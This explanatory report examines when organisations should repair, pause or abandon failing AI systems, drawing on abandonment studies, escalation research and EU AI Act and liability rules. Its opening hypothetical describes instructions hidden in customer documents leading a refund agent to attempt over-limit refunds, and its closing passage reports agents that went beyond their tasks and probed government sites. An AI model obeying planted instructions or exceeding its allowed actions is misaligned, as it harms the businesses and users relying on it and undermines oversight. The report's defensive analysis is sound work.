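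Fixing a failure doesn't always require an explanation either. Srivastava gives the hypothetical example of a refund agent. Instructions hidden in a customer's documents lead it to attempt a refund above its limit in 3 of 20 tests. The developers add a server check that blocks such refunds whatever the model requests. The hidden instructions still work on the model, but none of 60 forced attempts ends in a payment. The developers repair the deficiency, a missing check, without learning why the model obeyed the instructions.

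R-BED also treats old evidence according to the size of a change to the system. Each test result lists the parts of the system it depends on and how strongly it depends on them. By default, a major change to the model cancels any result that depends critically on it, a minor change calls for a retest, and a tiny change calls for a review. Results that don't depend on the model remain valid. The rules do not yet cover a long series of tiny changes, which could add up to a different system without ever cancelling a result.

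Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, and Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. R-BED also doesn't allow converting non-monetary harms into money to add them to financial ones, so it would rule out a calculation like the one above if the 600 points combined injuries to patients with staff costs. The calculation still shows when a diagnosis can matter, but a hospital that can't agree on such numbers is better off with an error limit.

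### The repair loop

Most failures have several plausible causes, and each can justify another repair. The hospital rewrites the prompt, and the misses continue. It replaces the triage guideline, then asks the vendor to lift the length limit. After every attempt, somebody can point to a cause that nobody has ruled out, so the hospital never treats a failure as final.

Some arithmetic shows why the loop is tempting and where it goes wrong. Suppose the hospital starts with three suspected causes it can repair, and there is a 60 per cent chance that one of them is the true cause. Suppose also that the failure has only one cause and that a repair aimed at it always works.

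| Possible cause | At first | After the prompt repair fails | After the guideline repair fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Triage guideline | 20% | 29% | 0% |
| Length limit | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| Something the hospital cannot repair | 40% | 57% | 80% |
| Chance that any repair will work | 60% | 43% | 20% |

Each failed repair makes the remaining suspected causes more likely. After two failures, the probability that the length limit is the cause has risen from 10 to 20 per cent, so an engineer who suspected it has better grounds for doing so. But the chance that one of the remaining repairs will work has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent. With the gains and losses used earlier, continuing is worth −171 points after the first failed repair and −400 after the second.

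A correct repair can appear to fail if several causes are active at once, as they were in Claude Code. If somebody thinks of a cause that was not on the list, its probability has to come out of the 40 per cent assigned to problems the hospital could not repair. If each new idea instead restores the chance of success to 60 per cent, no number of failures can count against the assistant.

Fixing only a suspected cause and keeping the system in use has had deadly consequences. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. After one of the early accidents, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a switch, modified the machine and kept it in use. More overdoses followed, and investigators eventually traced accidents to software errors.

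Repairs can also cause new failures. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) classified 384 failures in programs that language models had written and then revised on request. In 110 of them, a newly added check rejected input that the program was supposed to accept. Something similar could happen at the hospital if the assistant were told to take chest pain more seriously and then marked every mention of heartburn as urgent. In *CUADebug* (2026), researchers restarted failed runs by computer-using agents just before the original mistake. Without being given a diagnosis, the agents avoided that mistake but made a new critical one in 20 reruns. After a few repairs, the hospital may no longer know whether a failure comes from the old fault or from one that a repair introduced.

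### Ways out of the loop

The simplest remedy is a cap on repair attempts, and Tewari gives some theoretical support for one. In Tewari's model, each repair to an agent's plan adds "patch debt", which makes the plan more burdensome to run. If that burden grows large enough, the best policy is to make a limited number of repairs and then rebuild the plan from scratch. If it stays small, patching forever can be best. But every repair in the model works, at least until the next disruption. The result can therefore justify continued patching by a software team that fixes a new fault each month, but not by one that has failed five times to fix the same fault. A sensible cap would count only failed repairs.

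A team can evade such a cap by putting ten changes into one attempt. A deadline is harder to evade, but it can end a search too soon. Anthropic took 47 days after the first harmful change to diagnose the decline of Claude Code, and all three causes were repairable. A 30-day deadline for abandoning the product would have been a mistake, though the same deadline for a rollback or a pause would have done much less harm.

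A failing system can also stay in use without anybody deciding that it should, and naming a decision-maker solves this problem. R-BED requires every permission to deploy to have an author, a date and an expiry date, and the system stops if nobody renews the permission before it expires. Where the possible harm is severe, the decision-maker must not be the person who evaluated the system or the one responsible for the business that depends on it, so the decision goes to somebody with less reason to believe that one more repair will work. That person could still renew the permission every month, so the rule works best together with an error limit or a cap.

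### Who has to prove what

After a failure, the burden of proving whether the system is safe enough could fall on those who want to continue the deployment or on those who want to stop it. Who bears that burden matters most when the cause is unknown, because both sides may then be unable to prove their case.

Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that those who want to use an opaque system must justify doing so. They write mainly about the armed forces, but apply the argument to other fields, including medicine. Other things being equal, they hold, the default should be not to deploy such a system, because nobody can reliably predict its mistakes. They make an exception if the system clearly improves outcomes, streamlines the work or achieves the same result with fewer resources. This exception is wide, because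 most organisations buy AI for one of these reasons. A message-sorting assistant that saves nurses' time would qualify at first. Once it has missed five urgent messages in 100, the hospital would have trouble arguing that it clearly improves outcomes, and the time saved would have to justify the risk by itself.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) puts the burden on the companies that make such systems, before deployment. It considers a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to publish how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It relies on more than 130 factors, yet in data from one Florida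 county it was about as accurate as three simple rules based on age, sex and earlier offences.

Interpretable models also make failures easier to diagnose. Rudin argues that adding a separate explanation tool to a black box can make diagnosis harder, because engineers then have to troubleshoot two models instead of one. In the decision model, a hospital with an interpretable assistant has done much of the work of diagnosing failures in advance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

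Rudin's case is strongest for structured data, such as ages and numbers of convictions, and weaker for free text. In the triage tests by Basu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught about five times as many hazards as the readable keyword rules. Neither is good enough, but the rule Rudin considers would not forbid the language model just because the keyword rules exist. Rudin also concedes that if governments applied the rule too broadly, companies might avoid fields where machine learning could help society.

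The main objection to placing any burden on those who want to continue is that stopping can also cause deaths or financial losses. Wood and Rebera accept this. They describe a commander who can handle the present threat unaided but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened a second front. If no other help is available, relying on an opaque system for part of the work may be safer than letting an exhausted person make every decision. A hospital in a flu epidemic could be in the same position, with too few nurses to read every message within a day.

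Stopping was worth 0 in the decision model because the nurses could take over without loss. If stopping would delay care, with a loss of 300 points, the hospital should continue whenever 1,000p − 600 is greater than −300, which means whenever the chance of a repairable cause is above 30 per cent instead of 60. The burden of proof therefore depends on how good the alternative to each deployment is.

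The hospital partly controls how good its alternative is. Wood and Rebera say the commander should look for a more predictable system, or a subordinate with time to spare, before turning to an opaque system. If the hospital can bring in temporary nurses and reduce the loss from stopping from 300 points to 100, the break-even chance rises from 30 to 50 per cent, and a doubtful repair is no longer worth the risk.

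## What has led organisations to stop using AI systems?

Researchers have documented more than a hundred cases in which organisations abandoned or suspended AI systems. Most did so because of public pressure, legal action, finances or disappointing results. Few seem to have waited to find out why the system had gone wrong.

### Six phases of a campaign

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics considered harmful, in fields such as policing, welfare benefits, hiring and social media. Some of the algorithms were trained models and others were hand-written rules. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 by the time of the study. The researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so this figure is not a success rate for such campaigns. They also counted a product as abandoned even if only some of its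 users had dropped it. For example, the 24 include PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, although only some of the dozens of US police departments that had used it gave it up.

The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, sometimes repeating or skipping one:

- *Discovery*: people learn that the algorithm exists, or that it does harm.
- *Diagnosis*: critics gather evidence about what it does and how it came into use.
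- *Dissemination*: they take their case to the press, social media or the street.
- *Dialogue*: the owner responds, often by denying the problem at first.
- *Decision*: the owner, a court or a legislature has the algorithm repaired, left alone or withdrawn.
- *Death*: the owner changes to another way of working, and people whom the algorithm harmed may seek redress.

Organisations can take days or years to stop using an AI system. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, giving weight-loss advice that could trigger an eating disorder. A vice-president of the association accused the activist of lying. Two days after the post, the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

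Tessa was easy to switch off because nothing else depended on it. Johnson and colleagues found that algorithms built into an official procedure lasted longer, because the office that ran them had to find another way to make its decisions. Consumer products also disappeared faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them.

### Diagnosis from outside

The critics in these campaigns relied on a system's outputs and on records of how it was designed and introduced. They rarely had access to its inner workings.

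In an audit of outputs, auditors feed many inputs into a system and measure what comes back. The best-known example, *Gender Shades*, compared the accuracy of commercial facial recognition for people of different races and genders. Many organisations later cited its results when they suspended the sale or use of the technology. But outsiders can't audit a tool that only a social worker or police officer can operate, and they may not know what information it uses. Jordan's government, for instance, refused to release the poverty indicators used by an algorithm that allocates cash assistance.

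Some critics gathered their own evidence about AI systems. When Missouri published its plan for an algorithm to decide who qualified for home care, legal-aid groups and researchers asked home-care nurses to fill in the new assessment for 1,200 patients. The researchers concluded that the algorithm would severely cut care for a large group of residents and that it contained logical errors. In Spain, the interior ministry declined requests to audit its tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, so a non-profit interviewed women the tool had assessed.

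Evidence about design decisions can come from public records. In Pittsburgh, students filed a public-records request to learn how the city had introduced a predictive policing program. The documents showed that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities the program would help to police.

These methods often show who is harmed but not what in the system causes the harm. For example, an audit can show that a face-matching product makes more mistakes with darker-skinned women, but the cause might be its training photographs, its weights or the threshold at which it declares a match. The Missouri researchers got closer to a cause because the state had published the rules, so anyone could check them for errors.

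The main complaint in Pittsburgh was that the city had introduced the program without asking the people it affected, so finding a technical fault or making the program more accurate would not have answered it. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about surveillance, where better technology can do more damage to civil rights. These cases are a problem for the third step of the argument from an unknown cause, under which every decision to stop depends on whether the failure can be repaired. A defender could reply that they are not failures in the relevant sense, since the systems did what their owners wanted. This reply saves the step only by limiting it to systems whose purpose nobody disputes.

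### Three years in Arkansas, two weeks in Oregon

Arkansas began using an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care each Medicaid recipient would get. Most recipients lost hours, and the cuts drastically changed daily life for many people with chronic disabilities. One of them wrote to ask the state to switch off the algorithm and go back to assessment by people. No one in the state could explain why this person's hours had fallen.

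State officials resisted the campaign that followed. The algorithm stayed in use for three more years, until pressure from recipients, lawyers and the press led to a state court ruling that invalidated it. According to Johnson and colleagues, courts found that the home-care algorithms in both Arkansas and Idaho broke existing laws on due process and administrative procedure. These laws cover how an authority treats people and makes its rules, so a judge can apply them without knowing which line of code caused a particular cut.

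After the ruling, Arkansas officials rushed to introduce a new procedure. The state paid 460,000 dollars to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of other people with similar cuts received nothing. Legal action was also expensive for the critics in Idaho, where the recipients' lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than 40,000 dollars on expert advice before they reached a settlement.

Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting a tool that helped staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect. In April 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation that linked tools of this kind to racial disparities. US Senator Ron Wyden immediately asked the department about bias. Two weeks after the story appeared, the department decided to stop using the tool.

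The published accounts of the two cases attribute neither decision to the discovery of a technical fault. In Arkansas, the lack of an explanation was part of the complaint, because people can hardly contest a cut that nobody can explain to them. In Oregon, the timing suggests that publicity was decisive. The department may have had other reasons, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that organisations often have motives that do not appear in public sources.

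### Cancelled public services

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Public bodies stopped 31 after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoria imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition. The researchers recorded every factor that seemed to have influenced each decision, so one system can appear in several rows.

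| Factor | Systems out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The agency or politicians doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Official concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems of procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
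| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 |

Doubts about whether a system worked are the most common factor, which fits the argument for error limits. But the table does not show that poor results were usually enough on their own to end a system's use. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or a legal challenge. "Legal action" is a broad label, since nine of the 19 cases were city councils voting to ban a technology.

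The German state of Baden-Württemberg reached its decision more easily. It invited independent outsiders to evaluate PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was trying out, and their review informed its decision to drop the system. The state had planned a test and had somebody ready to act on the result, while most of the other public bodies seem to have had no such arrangement.

### Why two samples give different reasons

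Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, compared abandonments that became public with ones that practitioners reported privately. For the public cases, they searched a database of AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal, and 91 of these described an organisation abandoning an AI system. In 85 per cent of those 91 cases, the organisation had already deployed the system.

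Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions. The most common were discrimination and privacy, at 41 cases each. Shortages of money, expertise or computing power contributed to only four. For the other factors, the figures in the paper's text differ from those in its summary table. Feedback from users, experts and campaigners contributed to 48 cases according to the text and 45 according to the table, and legal concerns to 38 and 37. The largest difference is for the organisation's internal priorities and politics, with three cases in the text and ten in the table.

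The researchers also surveyed 28 people who worked on AI systems. The respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned. Eleven had run into problems during development, such as data that the team could not collect or label, and only one had reached deployment. Half of the 12 involved a shortage of resources, and only three involved ethical concerns.

Most of the contrast probably comes from how the cases were found. A database built from news reports picks up systems that the public has encountered and somebody has accused of harm. When a team gives up a project because it can't get the data, journalists are unlikely to hear of it. Suppose that organisations abandon 100 systems, ten because of a public scandal and 90 for quiet internal reasons. If the press reports eight of the scandals and one of the quiet cases, eight of the nine abandonments in a database, or 89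 per cent, will involve a scandal. That is the same share as in the real database, although scandals caused only ten of the 100 decisions in this example.

The survey has the opposite bias. Practitioners know about budgets and missing data, but they may not know what worried senior managers or the legal department. The survey also can't show how common any reason is, because it has only 12 cases, which came from volunteers.

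Public explanations can also mislead. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for producing misinformation. Stanford took it down, and the only reason Chappidi and Singh found in the spokesperson's public statement was the expense of maintaining it. That may have been the real reason or just the easiest one to give.

Many abandoned systems also return to use. Chappidi and Singh excluded several cases because the owner had only moved, paused or altered the system. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept operating them in Pittsburgh. Johnson and colleagues report that PredPol's maker changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product, and another police-technology company later acquired some of its intellectual property. An organisation can therefore stop using a system that remains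 in use elsewhere.

### How often a located cause settled the matter

None of these studies recorded whether anyone had found the cause of a failure before the organisation decided to stop, but their findings suggest that this was uncommon once a system was in use. Johnson and colleagues found that owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems and that relatively few explained why publicly. Those who did often cited the harm. Chappidi and Singh found development problems in about a quarter of their public cases, but nearly all of those involved poor performance, which shows that a system failed but not why.

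Knowing the cause of a problem seems to have mattered more in decisions to stop before deployment. One practitioner in the survey described a project to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuse. The team could not get reliable data on which operations were guilty, so it had no way to train or check a model, and it stopped at the planning stage. The team knew what the obstacle was and that it would be hard to remove. The argument from an unknown cause treats this kind of reasoning as necessary, and it is easiest when a project lacks something it needs, such as data, rather than when a finished system has a fault.

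Knowing the cause of a failure does not guarantee a decision to stop either. From 2016, an Australian government scheme later known as Robodebt demanded repayments from welfare recipients by comparing the income they had reported with their tax records. The tax records gave a yearly total, which the system spread evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars between January and June, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits, would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those spent out of work. No adjustment to the formula can fix this, because a yearly total does not show when the money arrived. Redden and colleagues report that such errors wrongly targeted thousands of people, who then had to prove their innocence, and that it took legal challenges to stop the system in 2019.

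Finding the cause of a failure has therefore been neither necessary nor sufficient for stopping a deployment. It probably decided the outcome in only a small minority of the publicly documented cases, though engineers may have found some faults that their employers never disclosed. This is evidence against the third step of the argument as a description of how organisations decide. It does not prove that they decided well, since publicity can lead an organisation to drop a system that a modest repair would have saved. Johnson and colleagues give Epic's sepsis model as an example of repair. When Wong and colleagues compared the original and redesigned versions on the same patients, the redesigned one predicted sepsis better.

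### Why organisations carry on

Some organisations continue with an AI system when their own staff think they should stop. This happened with five systems in Chappidi and Singh's survey, including a tool for detecting disease outbreaks and another for extracting details from leases. The practitioner who worked on the lease tool had warned the client that it might invent information, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Most of the practitioners surveyed knew of no formal process for deciding whether a system should go ahead, and without one, staff have no obvious place to raise a warning and the project continues by default.

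Psychologists have studied a further reason, *escalation of commitment*, which means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already put into it. In 1976 Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should get 10 million dollars for research, learned whether that division had done well or badly, and then divided another 20 million between the two. The others made only the second decision, after reading that a predecessor had made the first.

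Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about 13.1 million dollars on average, compared with about 9.4 million from those who had inherited a predecessor's bad choice and about 9.2 million from those whose own choice had done well. Students gave much more only when the results were bad and the original choice was theirs, perhaps because they wanted to prove it right.

Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had less clear results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one with mixed results and one that failed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for the effect of personal responsibility. Personal responsibility may well make people persist, but the size of the original effect is not a reliable guide to what managers will do.

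Research on software projects suggests that people also persist with a project because the end seems near, a tendency called the *completion effect*. By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of software projects escalate, and fewer than a quarter of those are completed and judged successful by auditors. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) tested four theories of why this happens and found some support for all of them. The completion effect best distinguished escalated projects from others, correctly classifying more than 70 per cent of each group.

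Being close to the end can be a good reason to continue. Suppose a working triage system would be worth £1 million to a hospital and would cost £500,000 to build. At the start, the project makes sense if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. Once the hospital has spent £450,000, finishing would cost only another £50,000, so continuing makes sense if the chance is above 5 per cent. The money already spent should play no part in the decision, but the progress made with it matters because it lowers the remaining cost.

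The remaining cost may be higher than it looks. If a £50,000 repair that was expected to be the last leads to four more at the same price, the remaining bill is £250,000, and the project needs a 25 per cent chance of success to be worth continuing. A hospital in the repair loop underestimates the cost each time it counts only the next repair. This mistake is easier to make when the cause of the failure is unknown, because nobody can say how many repairs remain.

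One remedy is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first. Most earlier research had used students, so Kenneth Dunegan tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. Srivastava's R-BED scheme has a similar rule for systems that could do severe harm. Dunegan's study did not support a second proposed remedy, reducing the risk that the project will fail.

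Explanations can also keep a system in use. *Mitigating Discontinuance in Medical AI Systems* reports an online experiment with 227 medical experts who saw an AI system make a mistake. Those who also got an explanation of how the system reached its decisions were less likely to stop using it. This helps if the system is better than the alternative, but an explanation does not correct the error, so it could also keep a poor system in use.

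### When staff lose the tool

Stopping an AI system returns the work to people, who may have become worse at it or never learned it properly. Bauer, Nofer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* with 291 people recruited online in Great Britain. In each round of an investment game, participants had to work out whether a market was in a high or low state, using the opinions of four imaginary experts. Some experts were more reliable than others, and which ones to trust depended on the state of the economy, which stayed hidden until the end of each game. The pattern never changed, so participants could learn it from the feedback after every decision.

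Each participant played twelve games of five rounds. A randomly chosen group of 149 people also saw a machine-learning model's predictions, which were right about 85 per cent of the time. After six games the predictions disappeared without warning. The other 142 people never saw them.

| Correct decisions | People who started with the model | People who never had it |
|---|---|---|
| First six games | 71.7% | 60.2% |
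| Last six games, without the model | 61.9% | 65.1% |

Users made better decisions while they had the model, but did worse than the other group once it was no longer available. They had learned less about the experts because they had not needed to. They followed the model more over time but did not get better at noticing when it was wrong. This should worry organisations that rely on staff to catch an AI system's errors.

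Over all twelve games, the people who started with the model were still correct more often, in 66.8 per cent of decisions against 62.7. The gap after the withdrawal also shrank, from almost 5 percentage points in the first game without the model to about 1 point in the last. The 3.2-point difference across the last six games is statistically significant by the published test, but that test treats each decision as independent. Each person made 30 decisions in those games, so the result is less certain than it appears.

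Seeing the model fail early seems to have helped people make better decisions. By chance, 12 per cent of its users saw it make a mistake in the first round. They overruled it more often afterwards, and in the last six games they made 65.4 per cent of their decisions correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent for its other users. The group had only about 18 people, so the finding is no more than suggestive, but it supports telling staff plainly that a tool makes mistakes and showing them examples.

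The experiment measured people who had never learned a task, whereas a hospital's nurses could sort messages before the assistant arrived. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how experienced staff can lose a skill. An accounting firm had relied for years on software that automated one of its procedures. When the firm switched to a less automated program, the accountants could no longer carry out the procedure, which disrupted the firm's work. According to the researchers, relying on the software had made people complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, practised less and checked its results less carefully, which made them rely on it even more. Staff and managers may not notice the loss while the software works.

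At the hospital, the harm from stopping can therefore grow with time. Its nurses might be able to take over without loss in the first month but delay urgent care after three years without practice. The case for keeping a faulty assistant would then be stronger, even though the assistant had not improved. If nurses keep sorting a random share of the messages, they stay in practice and the hospital can compare their sorting with the assistant's.

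## What do laws and developers' own rules require when a failure is unexplained?

Courts found that Arkansas and Idaho broke ordinary administrative law in how they used home-care algorithms, and nobody had to trace a technical fault first. Lawmakers and AI developers have since written rules specifically for AI. Depending on the rule, a company may have to correct or withdraw a system, report an incident, compensate a victim or hold back a model. These duties generally apply even before anyone has explained the failure, but the conditions that trigger many of them are so vague that people can dispute whether they have been met.

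### Correcting or suspending a system in the EU

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring and for emergency patient triage. It distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, from *deployers*, who use it. Suppose the hospital is in the EU, its message-sorting assistant counts as high-risk, and all the requirements already apply, though not all of them do yet.

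The vendor is the provider. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 20*, a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system breaches the Act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. If the provider learns that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer if the deployer reported the danger. The vendor can't wait for its investigation to end before taking corrective action, because both duties are immediate, but it can disable the assistant without knowing what to repair.

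However, the vendor has to act only if it has reason to suspect a breach. The Act requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate, and the vendor may argue that a tool of this kind can miss a few urgent messages and still meet that standard.

The hospital's own duty depends on risk instead. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk. It must also inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay. The hospital does not have to show that the assistant is defective, and it must suspend even if a repair is possible. This contradicts the third step of the argument from an unknown cause, at least when the decision is only whether to pause. The article sets no condition for ending the suspension.

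The reference to instructions means the hospital does have to know something about the fault. Suppose the vendor's instructions tell nurses to open the routine pile every day, and nobody opened it at the weekend. Article 26 then requires the hospital to start following the instructions, but the harm gives it no reason to think that correct use is dangerous. If the hospital can't tell whether the assistant or the weekend rota caused the harm, it probably has to suspend use, because the duty applies if correct use *may* be dangerous.

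The Act does not set an error rate at which a danger becomes serious enough. *Article 79* takes its definition of risk from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. Five misses in 100 messages might be unacceptable at a hospital whose nurses miss one in 100, and acceptable at one whose nurses miss six.

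### Reporting before anyone knows why

The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, they must report as soon as they suspect a link. The article also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

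| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The causal link runs from the system to the harm. If the assistant marked a message about chest pain as routine and the patient was treated too late, the link is at least likely, even if nobody knows why the assistant labeled it that way. The link can also be indirect. An incorrect medical analysis by an AI system is one example in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm's reading of draft guidance that the Commission announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

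A provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and send the rest later. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can conflict with a quick repair. A vendor that rewrites the prompt on the evening of the incident without keeping a copy of the old one may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. Switching the assistant off protects patients and leaves the evidence intact. The hospital must keep the assistant's logs for at least six months, which helps an investigation unless the harm takes longer than that to appear.

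The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If it evaluates the system and finds a breach of the Act, it can order the vendor to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the vendor doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict the system or ban it from the national market. The authority needs to identify the breach and the risk, but not the technical cause.

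For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the assistant counts as a medical device, its vendor would report a patient's death under the separate medical device rules.

### What applies now

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 20 and 26 of the AI Act, which had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, the provisions that the omnibus did not postpone, chiefly those on transparency,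 kept their August 2026 starting date.

Article 73 is among those provisions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define them have been postponed, so it is hard to see which systems anyone must report on before December 2027. An authority acting under Article 79 faces a similar difficulty, because most of the requirements it would test a high-risk system against do not apply yet.

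If a vendor puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The rule on design changes gives vendors an incentive to leave a faulty design alone, because redesigning an assistant that has missed emergencies may bring the whole set of duties on them.

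### Who pays for a failure that nobody can explain

An injured patient can also seek compensation. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or the loss of private data, so the hospital can't use the directive to recover its own losses.

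The patient normally has to prove three things: the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. An opaque system can make the defect and the link almost impossible to prove. The directive's remedies correspond closely to Burrell's three sources of opacity:

- *Secrecy.* If the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor fails to do so, the court presumes that the product is defective.
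- *Lack of skill.* The court can require the vendor to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand.
- *Scale and complexity.* If the patient still faces excessive difficulties, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what the court is to presume is likely.

To benefit from the last rule, the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. According to DataGuidance, the directive's introductory text makes clear that claimants should give arguments for the difficulty but need not prove it. The reason for easing the burden, quoted in the National Law Review, is that manufacturers "have expert knowledge and are better informed than the injured person".

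In simpler cases, where an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, a court presumes a defect. An example is an agent that deletes someone's family photographs while tidying a folder. A misfiled message is less obviously a malfunction, so the patient would more probably need the rule on complexity.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions, which changes how much an explanation is worth to it. Suppose ten patients each suffer €100,000 in damage. In each case there is a 70 per cent chance that a defect in the assistant was responsible, but nobody can establish which seven or so patients it harmed. Suppose also that the court counts 70 per cent as "likely" but would normally demand much stronger proof.

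| | Nobody can explain the failures | The vendor can explain all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Without the presumption | Vendor pays €0 | Vendor pays about €700,000 |
| With the presumption | Vendor pays €1,000,000 | Vendor pays about €700,000 |

Without the presumption, opacity saves the vendor about €700,000 and the patients bear the whole loss. The presumption turns that saving into a cost of about €300,000, so the vendor has a reason to spend up to that much on logs and diagnostic tools. The difference will vary by country, because the directive does not define "likely" and national courts differ in how much proof they normally require. The presumption may add little where a court already accepts anything more probable than not.

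The patient also has to do less to separate the causes. If the vendor built its assistant on another company's language model and that model is defective, the patient can claim from both the vendor and the model's developer. If a nurse also made a mistake, that does not reduce the vendor's liability. The vendor cannot avoid liability by showing that a later software update under its control introduced the defect.

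The vendor has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It cannot rely on this defence merely because no one can explain the defect. If a few hundred test messages would have revealed the missed emergencies, the vendor will have trouble arguing that the defect was undiscoverable.

The directive makes continuing more expensive, since each further injury can lead to another claim, but it does not order anyone to stop. It may also discourage recalls, because a court must consider any recall when deciding whether a product is defective. A vendor that fears lawsuits might therefore prefer to describe a withdrawal as routine maintenance.

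### A voluntary rule about results

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. The framework recommends, in Manage 2.4, that organisations have ways to replace, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use", and that they assign responsibility for doing so.

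This rule is similar to an error limit, but it doesn't specify a number. It depends on results, so an organisation can follow it without knowing why the system failed. But the organisation first has to write down what the system is for and what counts as falling short. Almost any result is consistent with "helps nurses with the inbox", so the organisation needs a standard it can check, such as "leaves no more than 3 urgent messages in every 100 it marks as routine".

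The emphasis on intended use also leaves out complaints like the one in Pittsburgh, where the main issue was the city's failure to consult residents rather than the results of its predictive policing program.

Assigning responsibility may be the most useful part of the recommendation, since most practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey knew of no formal process for these decisions.

### Stopping training and stopping a deployment

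Companies that develop the most capable models have adopted their own rules. Under such a rule, OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026 after incidents in which its agents went beyond what people had asked them to do. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story. The pause ended on 1 October, after less than two weeks.

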